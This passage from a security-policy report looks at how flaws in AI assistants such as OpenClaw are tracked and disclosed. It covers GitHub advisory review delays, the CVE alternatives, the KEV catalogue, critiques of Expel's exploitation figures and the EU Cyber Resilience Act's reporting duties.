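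Advisories that maintainers published on GitHub used to be reviewed quickly. Between June 2022 and August 2025, half were reviewed within about 11 hours and 95 per cent within five days. Advisories from the National Vulnerability Database took longer, though 78 per cent were still reviewed in that time.

To explain the two speeds, Segal and colleagues modelled the average time from a fix to GitHub's review as

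T = 1/(μ₁ − λ) + p/μ₂

λ is the number of advisories arriving each day, and μ₁ is the number GitHub can review each day. p is the share that goes through the National Vulnerability Database first, and 1/μ₂ is the average extra delay on that route. The estimates for the modelled set were 3.413 arrivals and 3.433 reviews a day, with 47.4 per cent of advisories taking the slower route. The formula gives an average wait of 129 days. A few very long waits raise this average far above the typical wait.

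The first term is about 50 days because the two rates are almost equal. If arrivals rose by 0.6 per cent, they would reach the review rate, and in the model the queue would grow without limit. The researchers chose the review rate to reproduce the observed waits, so it isn't a measurement of how fast GitHub's staff work. Still, the formula shows why a system that seems to be keeping up can suddenly fall far behind.

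*Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports 10,492 reviewed advisories published between January and 23 September 2026, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the three previous years. GitHub was reviewing about four times as many a day as in those years and still couldn't keep up.

| Month in 2026 when the reviewed advisory appeared | Median wait since the maintainers published it |
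|---|---|
| January | 0.4 days |
| May | 5.7 days |
| July | 29.3 days |
| September | 41.4 days |

OpenClaw had 629 reviewed advisories, more than any other project, but they made up only 6 per cent of the year's total, and the queue would have grown even without them. The table leaves out advisories still waiting on 23 September, so it can't show how long the newest ones will take. GitHub reviewed advisories roughly in order of arrival, often in large batches.

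The same study looked at 469 advisories whose linked code changes showed signs of AI coding agents, usually a credit in the description. Their median wait was 7.4 days on the maintainers' route, compared with 6.0 days for other advisories from the same months. Using an agent to write a fix doesn't seem to speed up its review.

A developer who builds a product on OpenClaw could therefore wait six weeks for a Dependabot alert about a flaw that attackers can already read about on OpenClaw's page. The delay makes little difference to most people who use OpenClaw as an assistant, because Dependabot checks the dependencies listed in a software project, and someone who installed OpenClaw on a laptop normally has no such project.

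### Whether anyone still needs the number

When VulnCheck tried to claim 170 OpenClaw flaws, some specialists asked why the flaws needed CVE numbers. Alexandre Dulaunoy, who heads the security research team at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, pointed out that GitHub's advisories were already documented and accessible. Gooding reports that Dulaunoy wants people to stop depending on one central source and to treat all sources as equally important. He doesn't think it matters much if two authorities then disagree about a flaw.

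Leonardo Lanzi, who leads the response team of Italy's research network, called a central archive a single point of failure. The CVE Program nearly became an example in 2025, when its government contract was about to expire and CISA stepped in at the last minute. Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho of the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has the same concern, but he told Help Net Security that the shared CVE system should stay and that more organisations should take responsibility for running it.

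Josh Bressers of Anchore agrees that other identifiers may be the long-term direction, and finds that the more mature security teams already use them. But he objects that many organisations still ignore any flaw without a CVE number, which he calls "an annoying reality".

Germany's cybersecurity agency warned the public about 18 OpenClaw flaws before most of them had CVE numbers, so Dulaunoy is right about people who read advisories. But Bressers is right about organisations whose scanners use only CVE records.

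Dulaunoy's proposal would also need a reliable way to tell when two entries describe the same flaw. OpenClaw's duplicate advisories show that this matching can easily fail even within one database. If everyone relied on GitHub's advisories instead, they would depend on another central organisation, whose review queue is growing.

### What the alternatives record

Dulaunoy's own organisation started one of the alternatives, GCVE, in 2025. Each participating authority can issue numbers without asking a central office, and existing CVE numbers remain usable. OSV, which Google started in 2021, collects advisories from GitHub and other open-source databases in a common format. An OSV entry can list a flaw's other identifiers, which partly solves the duplicate problem. OSV also covers malicious packages, which CVE normally excludes.

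The European Vulnerability Database, which ENISA opened in 2025, combines CVE records with information from suppliers and national response teams. Two registries cover only AI. The AI Incident Database collects cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, and the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) describes weaknesses in models and AI systems.

| System | What an entry records | Main users | Main gap for assistants |
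|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | One flaw, the product and the affected versions | Scanners, patching software, compliance teams | Many flaws get a number late or never |
| GitHub advisories | The flaw, the package, and affected and fixed versions | Developers, Dependabot | Skills usually have no package name |
| OSV | The same, with the flaw's other identifiers | Developers, dependency scanners | It needs a package or code repository to match |
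| GCVE | A flaw numbered by any participating authority | Security response teams | Tools built around CVE may ignore its numbers |
| European Vulnerability Database | The flaw, its fix and whether attackers use it | European authorities and companies | It relies heavily on CVE records |
| AI Incident Database | A harmful event and the AI system involved | Researchers, policymakers | It doesn't match flaws to installed versions |
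| AVID | A weakness in a model or AI system, with evidence | AI researchers and developers | Ordinary scanners don't use it |

GitHub and OSV provide nearly everything an administrator needs about a broken permission check in OpenClaw, as long as the scanner reads them. An AI registry is a better place to record evidence that a model often follows injected instructions, but an entry there won't trigger an alert on users' machines. A flawed skill doesn't fit well in any of these databases.

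GCVE also has an optional label for whether AI helped write an entry and how much of the result a person reviewed, according to its *AI-Assisted Vulnerability Information Annotation* (2026). A search for that label would find AI-assisted entries about any kind of software and miss human-written ones about OpenClaw.

### What attackers have exploited

An administrator who can't fix everything will usually start with the flaws that attackers already use. CISA's KEV catalogue is the best-known list of these. US federal civilian agencies must fix its entries by set dates, and many companies follow it too. A flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy to enter the catalogue, so one with only a GitHub advisory can't qualify, even if attackers are using it.

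Expel counted eleven AI-related entries up to 19 August 2026. Six were for Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and two were for LiteLLM, which passes requests to different models. The other three were for Ray and MLflow, which developers use to run and manage machine learning, and Trivy, a security scanner. None was for OpenClaw or a coding assistant. Most of these products run on servers that handle requests from a network, so attackers can reach them more directly than a program that listens only on its owner's laptop.

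Expel also reports that only 4.2 per cent of CVEs in AI products show evidence of exploitation, but this figure is much less reliable than it looks. Expel was tracking more than 1,250 CVEs from 50 vendors. It examined ten products in detail and picked the top three CVEs for each, or six for Langflow, which makes 33 in total. That is 2.6 per cent of 1,250, whereas the published figure fits 33 out of the roughly 770 CVEs in the ten products.

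The numerator of 33 also partly reflects the method. With three CVEs from nearly every product, the total would have been close to 33 however many flaws attackers had used. Expel counted public exploit code and high scores in the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days, but neither shows that an attack took place. Nine of the 33, or about 1.2 per cent of the 770, are on Expel's list of KEV entries.

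One of the three Claude CVEs had an EPSS score of 0.97 per cent. OpenClaw's one-click takeover scored 8.02 per cent, well above the median of about 0.35 per cent that Segal and colleagues found among advisories linked to AI coding agents. The median for the other advisories was almost the same. Claude Code's folder-trust flaw, which could run a project's code before the user had agreed, scored 30.23 per cent.

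Expel's base for OpenClaw is also far too small, since it tracked 102 CVEs and flyingpenguin had counted 413 records in May. Expel sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to these risks, but it doesn't exaggerate them in its main conclusion that few AI flaws need urgent action. The KEV entries support that conclusion better than the percentage does.

The absence of assistants from the KEV catalogue is only weak evidence that they are safe. A home user whose assistant leaks a password may never notice, and is unlikely to report it to CISA. The best-documented attacks on OpenClaw users also involved malicious skills and data-stealing programs, which often need no flaw with a CVE number, so fixing every KEV entry on time would not have stopped them.

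### The European duty to report exploitation

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required a manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The reports go to ENISA and a national response team through a shared platform. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents affecting their products. The reporting rules cover products already on the market.

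The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. If it doesn't do so in time, the response team can. This could warn someone who has never used a vulnerability scanner.

The reporting duty doesn't depend on a CVE number. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and that definition might cover a prompt injection that a CNA would refuse to give a CVE number. But unexploited flaws don't have to be reported, and most of OpenClaw's advisories describe flaws with no known attacks.

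Whether the duty applies to an open-source assistant depends on who supplies it and how. The Act covers software supplied as part of a commercial activity. OpenAI publishes the source code of Codex's command-line program but also sells subscriptions that people use with the program, so OpenAI would most likely count as the manufacturer. A company that builds OpenClaw into a product it sells is responsible for that product, including the OpenClaw code. Volunteers who contribute code to OpenClaw are not manufacturers.

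The OpenClaw Foundation might count as an "open-source software steward", the Act's term for an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards have lighter duties and can't be fined. They must report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in development, but the article that gives them this duty applies only from 11 December 2027, so on a plain reading the foundation doesn't have to report yet. As a result, the law may not require anyone to warn people who download OpenClaw for free, although it does require someone to warn customers who buy the same code in a commercial product.
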